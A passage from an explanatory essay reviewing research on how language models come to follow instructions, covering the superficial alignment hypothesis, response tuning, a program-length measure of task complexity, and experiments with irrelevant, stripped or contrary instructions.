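where response′ is a good answer to some other, randomly chosen instruction. Guessing would give 50%. The base Llama-2-7B ranked the right response higher 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning changed the models' behaviour a great deal, but it did not improve their ability to match answers to requests.

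That is good evidence that the models learn the link in pretraining, though the test is not very demanding. A random answer is usually about a different topic, so a model may only need to detect that a soup recipe shares words with a request for soup. The test also ignores whether an answer is correct. It therefore provides evidence about c in the earlier formula, the chance that the model takes the prompt as intended, but very little about s, its accuracy when it does.

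Some developers now mix instructions and responses into the pretraining data. If a base model was trained this way, a little further training could easily bring the behaviour back. The link between instructions and responses would still come from pretraining, but the experiment would no longer show that predicting ordinary text is enough to produce it.

Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that Llama-2-7B had seen instruction data during pretraining, because they had no guarantee about what its data contained. They therefore also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally add any instruction data. The results were similar, which makes the inference considerably stronger for these two models. We can't extend it to newer base models without checking their data. Ordinary web text also contains many pages of questions followed by answers, so pretraining with added instruction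 data differs from pretraining without it only in degree.

### Tuning on poems, recipes and chess games

The researchers also tested whether a model needs to see the right sort of answer during tuning. They tuned the same base models on a single narrow task, with answers that would be wrong for almost any other request. In the poetry data, for instance, each prompt asks for a poem with a given title, and the response is the poem. They then compared these models with the ordinary instruction-tuned ones on general requests.

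| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| 1,030 general answers, no requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |

Every dataset except chess produced a good deal of general instruction following. A model tuned only on poems usually answers a geography question with prose about geography. The model tuned on mathematics tended to end answers on any subject with four hash signs and a number, which is how that dataset marks a solution. When a request closely resembled the training problems, it used the full mathematical style.

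The models tuned on chess, by contrast, answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because chess games nearly always start with one of a few moves, so the model learns to assign very high probability to those moves at the start of any response.

These models could follow an instruction and still get the facts wrong. When asked how the US states got their names, one model answered that Georgia is named after "the King of Georgia" and Kentucky after a Colonel James Kent. The answer plainly addressed the question, but its history was wrong (Georgia is named after George II of Great Britain), and no amount of tuning on poems or code would likely fix that.

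A developer who tunes a model for one narrow job may expect it to do only that job, but it may well act as a general chatbot when users ask for something else. Hewitt and colleagues recommend safety tests that cover those other requests.

### Three rules and no training

Since such different kinds of tuning have much the same effect, the change they make to a base model may be simple. One hint comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, which found, according to Hewitt and colleagues, that the base model would have chosen the same token 77.7% of the time in good responses. But deciding which of the remaining tokens to change could still be hard. A weak chess program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, with the other 5% accounting for the difference in strength.

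So the researchers tried to write the change by hand. At each step, they multiplied the base model's probability for every possible next token w by a probability from a small program:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. The program gives each token a score r, and p_rules is proportional to e^r. A score of −4 therefore makes a token about 55 times less likely relative to a token with a score of zero. The program has three rules:

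- The marker that ends the response gains score steadily, by 15 points over 250 tokens, so that the model stops in reasonable time.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score throughout. The angle bracket gets −4, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, while the exclamation mark and some formatting characters get +1.
- Every token already used in the response gets −1.5, to discourage repetition.

With these rules and no change to its weights, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, about as many as after tuning on mathematics or poems. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about ending, to 14.3% without the rule about repetition, and to 16.3% without the fixed scores.

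The rules apply in the same way to every request, whether for a recipe or a poem, so whatever makes the answer fit the request must come from the base model. This makes the adapter a clearer demonstration than response tuning, which changes the weights in ways that are hard to inspect.

It also shows that much of a base model's failure can be mundane. According to Hewitt's post, untuned models ramble, repeat the formatting of the prompt, produce stock phrases such as "I don't know", or write one sensible sentence and then variations on it. The angle bracket is penalized because it begins the markers for the two speakers' turns. The base model's 2.4% score is therefore partly due to an unfamiliar prompt layout, and a layout it knew from the web might have brought out better answers.

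The researchers adjusted the adapter's rules by hand on 56 practice requests, so the rules contain some human knowledge about good answers. The researchers consider only one of the paper's three example responses really good, an explanation of kickball. Hewitt says that a model tuned on a single task probably doesn't learn these rules. They show only that a simple change can be enough to make a model follow instructions.

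### Objections to the superficial alignment hypothesis

All these experiments rely on win rates, and a judge may prefer an answer for its style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's general examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the less accurate LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

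This means we can learn hardly anything about skill from a win rate of 43%. It doesn't undermine the claim by Hewitt and colleagues that their models follow instructions, which is what they set out to test.

Raghavendra and colleagues then asked whether a few examples are enough. They tuned Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral models on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each curve. They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training set of several thousand.

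That is roughly the pattern we would expect if c rises quickly and s rises slowly. It counts against the strong reading of the hypothesis, on which tuning teaches only style. It isn't conclusive, because worked solutions may also make the model more likely to use a method it already had, and a model that skips a step will look like one that can't reason.

Their experiment with new knowledge has a similar ambiguity. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, the direct question might ask which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the two-step question who that artist's father is. They tuned one copy of the model on multi-step questions that contained no information about the events. When the prompt included the relevant event, the base model answered 49% of the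 direct questions correctly and the tuned model 86%. On the two-step questions, the scores were 34% and 71%. A model of this size can easily copy a name from the prompt, so much of the gain on direct questions probably comes from better instruction following. The gain on two-step questions could come from better instruction following or better multi-step reasoning.

#### An objection to the word "superficial"

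Nathan Lambert is a more sympathetic critic. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay on his blog Interconnects, he accepts that post-training (training after pretraining) mostly draws out and strengthens behaviour the base model already has. He compares the base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, which a team receives at the start of a season and then improves greatly through aerodynamics. For example, new post-training raised the average score of the open model OLMoE from 35 to 48 while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

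Lambert disagrees that the change is slight or only a matter of style. A base model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can learn to write out long reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests. He thinks developers can also teach entirely new skills at this stage, but that drawing out existing ones is much more efficient. He adds that it's hard to know whether a skill is new, because examples of it may well have appeared in the pretraining data.

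#### An attempt to measure the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to put a number on the superficial share. The last step in a language model multiplies its internal state f(x) by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score. The researchers froze the rest of a base model and trained only an adjustment to this matrix,

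scores = (W + ΔW) · f(x)

so that the base model's choices came as close as possible to those of a tuned model. Whatever this recovers, they call superficial, because the layers that process the text have not changed.

With Llama-2 models, the adjustment recovered all of the tuned models' gains in safety, an average of 78% of their gains in truthfulness and 58% of their gains on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The 13-billion-parameter base model solved 6.6% of these problems, the version with the new output matrix solved 22.6%, and the fully tuned model solved 32.4%.

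One GSM8K problem shows the difference. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts, two dozen cupcakes and six dozen cheesecakes, each at a different price per dozen. The base model just added up the three prices per dozen. With the new matrix, the base model set the problem out properly and worked out $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The tuned model did the same working and got the correct total, $694. Better layout had made the base model multiply where it should, but had not prevented the addition error. This is only one example, and the error could also be chance.

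Chen and colleagues also found that base and tuned models differ most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where the new matrix removes almost all the difference. Opening with "To find the total cost" instead of a heading can change the rest of the response. This may help explain the odd result in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) that ordinary instruction tuning leaves the average probability of the correct response almost unchanged, since a big change in the opening words can have little effect on the average over a long answer.

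Other recent evidence favours the hypothesis. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that instruction tuning improved OLMo 2 models' scores on explicit questions by up to 52.4 points, but not their scores on an implicit measure of the same ability.

### Measuring how much has to be added

Part of this dispute is over wording. Nobody had defined "superficial" exactly, so one side could point to 1,000 training examples and the other to scores that were still rising after 5,000. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition based on the length of computer programs.

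A task T, in their definition, consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each input, a set of possible outputs and a rule for scoring them. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The complexity of the task at a score of δ, given a model with weights θ, is then

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use the model

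A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. With a good language model, it might need only a few lines and a well-chosen prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

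This puts different kinds of evidence on one scale. LIMA suggests that a little data is enough, URIAL that a prompt is enough, and other work that it's enough to train a small number of extra weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn each of these into a Python program and count its bits:

- **Data:** The program contains training examples, tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The researchers compress the examples with the model itself, so that text the model finds predictable takes up little space. A passage to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits.
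- **Adapters:** An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The program contains the trained adapter, usually at 16 bits per weight, and needs none of the data that went into training it.
- **Prompts:** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. It puts this in front of each question and leaves the weights alone.

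The length includes the script but not standard software libraries, which the researchers treat as part of the machine. They tried many programs of each type and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score. Prompts generally did best at the shortest lengths, data at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

Some of the programs are very short. None of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6% on GSM8K by itself, but a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU.

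### The replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues by pointing to the δ in their definition. A model may need very little added information to reach a modest score but a great deal to reach a top score, so scores can keep rising without refuting the hypothesis. They give the same reply to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whom they also read as expecting a few examples to bring a model to its best score.

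Their results for Olmo3-32B support this. The first 545 bytes raised its GSM8K score to 72.2%, which was most of the gain. A program of about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long, raised it to 78.4%, and still longer programs did not substantially improve on that. This also casts some doubt on how Raghavendra and colleagues interpreted their mathematics scores, since a low score after 1,000 general examples may mean only that those examples were a poor way to bring out the model's mathematical ability.

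However, this reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The original version predicted that a small set of examples would be enough, which could have been proved wrong. The new version says that a "relatively small" program reaches a "relatively high" score, and the researchers decline to define either threshold. Its value lies more in the measurements, which show how large a program a particular model needs to reach a particular score.

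They argue, contrary to Chen and colleagues, that a change need not be in the output layer to count as superficial. When they tried that method on Olmo3-7B with GSM8K, it produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did. A small change elsewhere in the model could give higher accuracy with a shorter program.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, lends this some support. He trained simple classifiers on models' internal states to find out what information they contained, and compared the results with the models' own answers. The classifiers judged the truth of negated statements almost perfectly on every model, while several base models answered poorly until post-training repaired their answers. Those base models already had the information, as the hypothesis would predict, but the repair depended on the middle layers, not only on the last step. Post-training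 also made answers worse on average when models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text.

A short program can still teach a model something new. The rule for adding two columns of figures fits in a few hundred bytes, and a model that lacked it would gain a skill by learning it. A program's length measures how much information someone has to add, which is not quite the same as whether the model already had the skill.

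### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used their measure to compare stages of training. They looked for the best programs starting from each of three versions of Olmo3-7B: one with random weights, one after pretraining and one after post-training. One of their tests was IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys simple rules, such as using only lowercase letters.

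With random weights, the best score was 26.6%, presumably above zero because even nonsense can obey a rule such as leaving out commas. With the pretrained weights, the best score was 68.5%, but this took a program of about 2.5 × 10^7 bits, or 3 megabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10^4 bits, or just over a kilobyte, hardly changed the score. Results on GSM8K were similar. The best score was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights, which took a program of about 5 × 10^6 bits.

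Pretraining makes a good score possible, and post-training reduces the amount of added information needed to reach it. This is close to the idea of an old skill becoming reachable, but with the information needed measured in bits. Olmo3-7B's pretraining data came to about 24 terabytes, roughly eight million times the size of the 3-megabyte program.

However, post-training also raised the best score of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval and from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. No program the researchers tried got those higher scores from the pretrained version. Either post-training added some skill, or a better program exists and they didn't find it.

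No one can rule out that second possibility, because no procedure can compute the true complexity of a task in general. Every figure is an upper bound, since someone may find a shorter program. The researchers also had no good way to estimate how long a program would have to be without a model. They therefore assume that the tasks are complex without one, which is plausible but is half of what the hypothesis claims.

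The drop from megabytes to a kilobyte may be partly because the post-training data for both Olmo3 and SmolLM3 included training material for IFEval and GSM8K. The researchers acknowledge this, and they added translation and a set of inference problems to the comparison for that reason. The pretrained checkpoints also came from the end of the first stage of training. Olmo3-7B was trained on a further 150 billion tokens between that point and post-training, which may account for some of the improvement.

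The 3-megabyte program also relied on a larger model's training. IFEval has no training set, so the researchers made one by collecting correct answers from Olmo3-32B Thinking, which had already undergone reinforcement learning on the same kind of instruction. Their measure counts the bits in those answers but not the training that produced them.

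## Experiments that change the instruction and keep the input

A researcher can also keep the model and the input the same and change only the instruction. For example, the researcher can ask a model whether a film review is positive or negative, then give it the same review and ask for the opposite of the right answer. The model is equally good at judging reviews both times, so a difference in its answers must come from the instruction.

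Some researchers replace the instruction with nonsense or strip out its meaning. If the score stays the same, the model was probably not relying on what the instruction meant. Other researchers ask for something contrary to the usual task and check whether the model does the usual task anyway.

### Prompts about something else

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, ran the first kind of experiment on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompts. Some described the task properly, for instance with the words "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence. Others described a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. A third group put an irrelevant remark about cooking or grammar between the two sentences, and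 a few contained only the two sentences.

In most of the tests, the models first learned from a small number of solved examples that all used the same prompt. Models from 235 million to 175 billion parameters learned about as fast with an irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction. With no extra text, they usually did much worse.

In the zero-shot tests, T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, scored 78% when prompted to say whether the second sentence was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the prompt would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

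The required answer words affected performance more than the question did. For one small model, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median score by 22.2 points after 32 examples. A 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster from an irrelevant question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper question answered with "cat" or "dog".

#### What people do with the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant prompts. In a 2023 follow-up, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues tested this assumption and found it was wrong. One prompt put a complaint about Middle English inflections between the two sentences. People still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and got 79% right. Four instruction-tuned models scored between 67% and 83%. When a prompt gives no usable instruction, judging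 whether one sentence follows from the other seems to be the natural thing to do, so a good score on such a prompt isn't evidence of a fault in the model.

People and models did respond differently to misleading prompts. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the literal answer to the prompt was always the opposite of the inference answer, which is whether the second sentence follows from the first. One passage explained that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the prompt asked whether it had many words in common with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The literal answer is yes, but the inference answer is no. People usually did what the prompt said. T0++ and Flan-T5 often answered the inference question instead, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but its behavior varied a lot between prompts. When the prompt asked whether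 two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 answered every item as if it were an inference question.

This design is better than the original because each answer shows which task the model did. In the original experiment, a model could often give the right inference answer while doing some other task.

### Tuning on a list of labels

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed information from the instructions in the tuning data. They used Wang and colleagues' Super-NaturalInstructions tasks and a T5 model with 770 million parameters. For classification tasks, they reduced each written definition to a list of the allowed answers. For example, one task presents a story with two possible middles and asks which makes the story incoherent. Its definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that require free text, such as writing a question about a paragraph,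 they usually removed the whole definition.

They tuned one copy of the model on the full definitions and another on the stripped ones, then tested each on held-out tasks with the kind of definition it had trained on. The two did almost equally well, whether the tuning data contained 10 examples per task or 800. The researchers got a similar result with T0's training data, where a 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.9 with the original prompts and 60.7 with stripped ones. LLaMA-7B scored about three points lower with the stripped definitions than with the full ones.

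These results appear to conflict with FLAN's no-instruction ablation and Wang and colleagues' finding that definitions worked much better than task names. Kung and Peng answer that definitions help, but only by telling the model which outputs the task allows.

I think this goes a little too far.

The prompts in the main experiment also contained two solved examples, which can convey a lot about a task, especially when the rest of the instruction has been removed. Wang and colleagues found the large advantage for definitions when the prompt contained no examples. So Kung and Peng's experiment shows that a definition adds little once the model has a list of labels and some examples, but not that the models ignore what definitions mean.

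They also tuned models on examples with wrong answers of the right type. With up to 50 training examples per task, this barely lowered scores, and with 200 the model tuned on correct answers did slightly better. Wrong examples in the test prompts did lower scores, mainly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?" This suggests the models still used the examples in their prompts, even after tuning on wrong ones.

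In one case, full definitions seemed to help by repeating a label that most answers contained. The task was to say what a number in a text refers to, and 94% of the right answers contained the label REFERENCE followed by words from the text. Neither model got any of these exactly right, but the model tuned on full definitions wrote REFERENCE 55% of the time and the other model only 4%. As a result, the first model scored 33.8 points higher on a measure that rewards partial overlap. The definition used the word "reference" eight times, and Kung and Peng suspect that the model picked up on the repetition.

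*Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) analyzes the same dataset in finer detail, sorting the text of every definition into eight types of content that cover the input, the action and the output. According to Kung and Peng, it found that models did as well or better without most of the definition, provided that the definition still stated what the user wanted. That conclusion is milder than Kung and Peng's own, since they had removed the statement of what the user wanted too.

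### Guessing among the allowed answers

If the definitions contributed so little, the gains from tuning must have come from somewhere else. Kung and Peng measured how often the model answered a classification question with one of the allowed labels. After tuning on a single example per task, this rate rose from 27% to 97%, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 12.8% to 43%.

That looks like a large gain in skill. But a program that picks at random from the allowed labels scores 42.6%.

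The earlier formula, A = c·s + (1 − c)·g, shows how much of the gain format could explain. Let c be the share of answers that are allowed labels, set s to the 42.6% that guessing would score, and set g to zero, because an answer outside the list is always wrong:

- Before tuning: 0.27 × 0.426 = 0.115
- After tuning: 0.97 × 0.426 = 0.413

The real scores were 0.128 and 0.43. A model with no skill at any of these tasks could therefore have made nearly the whole 30-point gain just by learning to answer with a valid label. (The calculation is rough, because it multiplies averages over tasks with different numbers of labels.)

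This doesn't prove the model was guessing, because it could have been good at some tasks and consistently wrong on others. With 200 examples per task, its score rose to 52%, about nine points better than guessing and harder to attribute to format.

#### A model that scored below chance

The same check can reveal skill that a low score hides. T0 got only 34.0% of the classification questions right, which is worse than guessing, but only 65% of its answers were allowed labels. Kung and Peng then used constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing anything except one of the labels. T0's score rose to 51.3% with no change to its weights. That put it ahead of the 770-million-parameter model, which was tuned on ten examples per task and rose only from 44.3% to 47.1%.

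Constrained decoding also raised T0's low overall score on Wang and colleagues' held-out tasks from 32.3 to 40.7, so the unfamiliar definitions had evidently hurt the score in large part by leading T0 to answer in the wrong format.

Kung and Peng's tests of Alpaca, a LLaMA-7B model tuned on 52,000 general instructions, give some evidence that definitions can matter. They did not tune the model further. On tasks that require free text, it scored 44.4 with full definitions and 34.8 with stripped ones, even though every prompt also contained a solved example. On classification, it scored 45.1% with full definitions and 41.7% with stripped ones, but both scores are so close to the 42.6% for guessing that they show little about whether Alpaca understood the tasks.

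The researchers tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters. They note that a model may have some understanding of instructions from pretraining, which their experiments would not detect. Hewitt and colleagues' later results with response tuning make such understanding quite plausible.

### Asking for the wrong answer

Experiments with contrary instructions rely on the fact that a model that guesses will score around chance whatever the instruction. If a model scores far below chance, it must be using some information about the right answer.

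In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) wrote two prompts for each of nine datasets. One might ask for an appropriate ending to a sentence, and the other, the contrary prompt, for an inappropriate one. Larger GPT-3 models scored lower than smaller ones on the contrary prompts. The same was true of OPT, a family of base models from Meta, and of the instruction-tuned T0 and InstructGPT.

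The larger models' lower scores on the contrary prompts were a sign that they had become better at the task but still did not follow the instruction. If a model ignores the contrary instruction and picks the right answer with probability p, it scores p on the normal prompt and 1 − p on the contrary one, so its average is 50% whatever its skill. Jang and colleagues found averages of about 50% for nearly every model and method.

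Tuning small models on the contrary prompts did not solve the problem. The models got better at giving wrong answers but worse at giving right ones, and the average stayed near 50%. Three 13-year-olds who did a sample of the same tasks beat the best method by about 31 points.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain what happens when models do begin to notice the negation. They tested two-option questions containing words such as "not", or an added request to choose the wrong answer. Let p be the model's accuracy on the original question and q the chance that it takes the negation into account. If the two are independent, the score is

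q·p + (1 − q)·(1 − p)

Take three made-up models:

- Small, with p = 0.60 and q = 0.05: the score is 0.41.
- Medium, with p = 0.80 and q = 0.05: the score is 0.23.
- Large, with p = 0.90 and q = 0.95: the score is 0.86.

As models get larger, the score on negated questions falls and then rises sharply, even though skill at answering questions improves gradually throughout. Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in GPT-3 models. Accuracy on the original questions rose fairly steadily with size, but the ability to tell a negated question from its original rose suddenly. Better prompts and further training made that sudden rise appear in smaller models.

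The steady part of the result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers drew their 100 test questions from a set on which larger models had already done better. Some of the questions are also odd, such as one that asks which a child does not want, love or marriage.

#### An average that looks like guessing

In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told models to swap the answer labels, for example by writing "negative" for a positive film review. They used nine two-way classification datasets with 100 examples each. With the labels swapped, even GPT-4 scored about 50% on average, the same as random guessing.

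GPT-4's performance with swapped labels varied too much between datasets to be random guessing. On one set of film reviews, it followed the instruction nearly all the time and scored only five points lower than with normal labels. On SICK, an inference dataset, it almost never followed the instruction and scored 99 points lower.

Li and colleagues suggest that inference takes more reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to also swap its answer. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step greatly improved its scores on inference, which fits this explanation. Even with this prompting, its score across the nine datasets was 24.3 points lower than with normal labels.

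### A failure rate for contrary instructions

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, repeated this kind of test on five much newer models, all from Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 family and ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered every question twice, once under a normal instruction and once under an odd one. The odd instruction was to pick a wrong option in multiple-choice tests, give the opposite sentiment in sentiment tests, and give double the correct answer in arithmetic tests.

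Their failure rate is

P(original answer under the odd instruction | correct answer under the normal instruction)

The failure rate is calculated only on questions that the model got right under the normal instruction. This is meant to exclude cases where the model couldn't do the task. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems and still gives the original answer to 60 of those 80 when told to double the answer, its failure rate is 75%.

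Each type of task had three datasets, and each instruction had three wordings. The table gives percentages, averaged over the wordings, for one dataset of each type: RACE-Middle, a reading test for middle-school students; Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews; and MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems.

| Parameters | RACE-Middle, correct | RACE-Middle, failure rate | Film reviews, correct | Film reviews, failure rate | MultiArith, correct | MultiArith, failure rate |
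|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 93.6 | 8.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 81.1 | 98.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 90.6 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 36.8 | 48.3 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 92.8 | 25.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 95.0 | 4.2 | 92.0 | 8.6 | 97.0 | 17.7 |

On RACE-Middle, the smallest model kept choosing the right option when told to choose a wrong one, while the largest almost never did. The 4-billion-parameter model clearly had the task skill but often didn't follow the instruction. It got over 90% of the questions right when asked for the right option, but failed about 81% of the time when told to choose a wrong one.

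Another sentiment dataset, made up of short informal texts, separates instruction following from task skill even more clearly. Under the normal instruction, all five models were between 88% and 90% accurate. If someone had tested only the odd instruction and counted the opposite sentiment as correct, the scores would have been about 11%, 17%, 68%, 77% and 90%, from the smallest model to the largest. On a graph, an ability would seem to appear between 2 and 4 billion parameters, although the smallest model was already nearly as good at recognizing sentiment as the largest.

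### What a low failure rate can hide

A high failure rate is easy to interpret, because a model is very unlikely to keep choosing the original correct answer by accident. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a model that responds to the odd instruction by picking among four options at random will choose that answer 25% of the time. For sentiment tasks with two labels, random choice gives 50%.

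Two of the results for the 9-billion-parameter model are almost exactly at these levels: 25.1% on RACE-Middle and 49.9% on film reviews. From the RACE-Middle average alone, we can't tell whether the model followed the instruction on three quarters of the questions and ignored it on the rest, or was so confused by the instruction that it chose at random.

The 27-billion-parameter model's rates of 4.2% and 8.6% are much better evidence, because a model has to identify the right answer to avoid it that consistently.

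#### Different wordings, different results

The figures for mid-size models also depend heavily on the wording. On FinancialPhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. With three values, a spread that large around that average means at least one wording had a failure rate below 10% and at least one had a rate above 80%. The model could evidently reverse a sentiment when the request was worded suitably.

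Its film-review result has a standard deviation of 37 points, so coin flipping is probably not the whole explanation there either. The spread for RACE-Middle was only about six points, so coin flipping could be the whole explanation for that result.

Accuracy sometimes varied widely even among the normal instructions. On one arithmetic dataset, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 points across three ways of asking it to solve the problem.

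#### Arithmetic and doubled answers

In the arithmetic tests, the failure rate counts only repetitions of the original answer. If the original answer is 12 and the model is told to double it, neither 24 nor 37 counts as a failure. Farajidizaji and Raina never scored whether the model doubled the answer.

This matters most for the smallest models. Under the normal instruction, the 0.8-billion-parameter model solved about 16 of the 180 MultiArith problems and the 2-billion-parameter model about 11. The 2-billion-parameter model's failure rate of 21.5% therefore amounts to two or three problems. Many of its other answers were probably wrong numbers rather than correctly doubled ones, since it got 94% of these simple arithmetic problems wrong under the normal instruction.

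The smallest model also gave the original answer to 14.8% of the problems when told to double it, but to only 8.7% when just told to solve them. Its normal score must therefore understate its arithmetic, and the problems that count towards its failure rate are an odd selection.

For the same reason, the rise from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion is hard to interpret. Farajidizaji and Raina suggest that the largest model sometimes goes back to the familiar task. That may be right, but the 9-billion-parameter model could also have a lower rate because it got the doubling wrong more often. Checking the stored answers for the doubled number would help show which explanation is right. The rate for the largest model also varied by about nine points between wordings.

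#### No room to reason

The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning. For multiple-choice and sentiment questions, they looked only at the probabilities of the allowed answers at the first step of generation. A model therefore had to work out the right answer and choose a different one before writing anything. Some small models may have understood the instruction but been unable to do both at once, in which case they failed partly for lack of skill.

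*Inverse IFEval*, by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), suggests that reasoning helps. One part of this test gives a model a list of easy questions and asks it to answer a certain number correctly and the others incorrectly. In English, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before answering scored 58%, and the non-reasoning model of the same size scored 22%. For the 30-billion-parameter models, the scores were 57% and 14%. The reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

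Scores on this part ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94% for OpenAI's o3-mini, even though all the models tested could presumably name the largest planet. Newer models have since replaced all of them. *Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to tuning data in which people nearly always write correct, tidy answers. That seems likely, but the study didn't test it by changing the data.

### Changing a correct answer

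A stricter test requires one exact output, so that neither a random choice nor a wrong number can pass for following the instruction. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, ran such a test using five sets of questions. They tested models from several families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The models had to find the right option and then change it, for example by writing it in capitals, reversing its letters or adding one to it if it was a number. Other instructions asked for the wrong options in sorted order. The models could reason before answering.

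Even writing out the text of the right option instead of its letter lowered scores by about 20% on average. The further instructions did more damage. These are some of the results, with the loss given as a share of the normal score:

| Model | Correct when giving the letter | Average loss with further instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 36% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 75% | 52.8% |
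| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 81% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 79% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 83% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 36.2% |

The figures for the largest Llama model and GPT-4o come from a smaller version of the test, so they are not perfectly comparable with the rest. Still, within a family, larger models lost less of their score, even where they were only slightly better at the original questions. Farajidizaji and Raina found a similar trend with size in Qwen3.5.

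These losses partly reflect a lack of skill, not just failures to follow instructions. Reversing the letters of a word is hard for a model that reads text in chunks of several letters, so it may understand the request and still get the letters in the wrong order.

Some of the instructions avoid this problem because they don't apply to the question. If the prompt says to add one to a numerical answer and the right answer is "photosynthesis", the model only has to write "photosynthesis". The strongest models still lost 10–15% of their score on most instructions of this kind, and Phi and Qwen models lost 20–30%. Difficulty with arithmetic can't be the reason, since there was no arithmetic to do. But the model still has to recognize that the instruction doesn't apply, which may be hard if the wording is complicated.

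#### Sorting the mistakes

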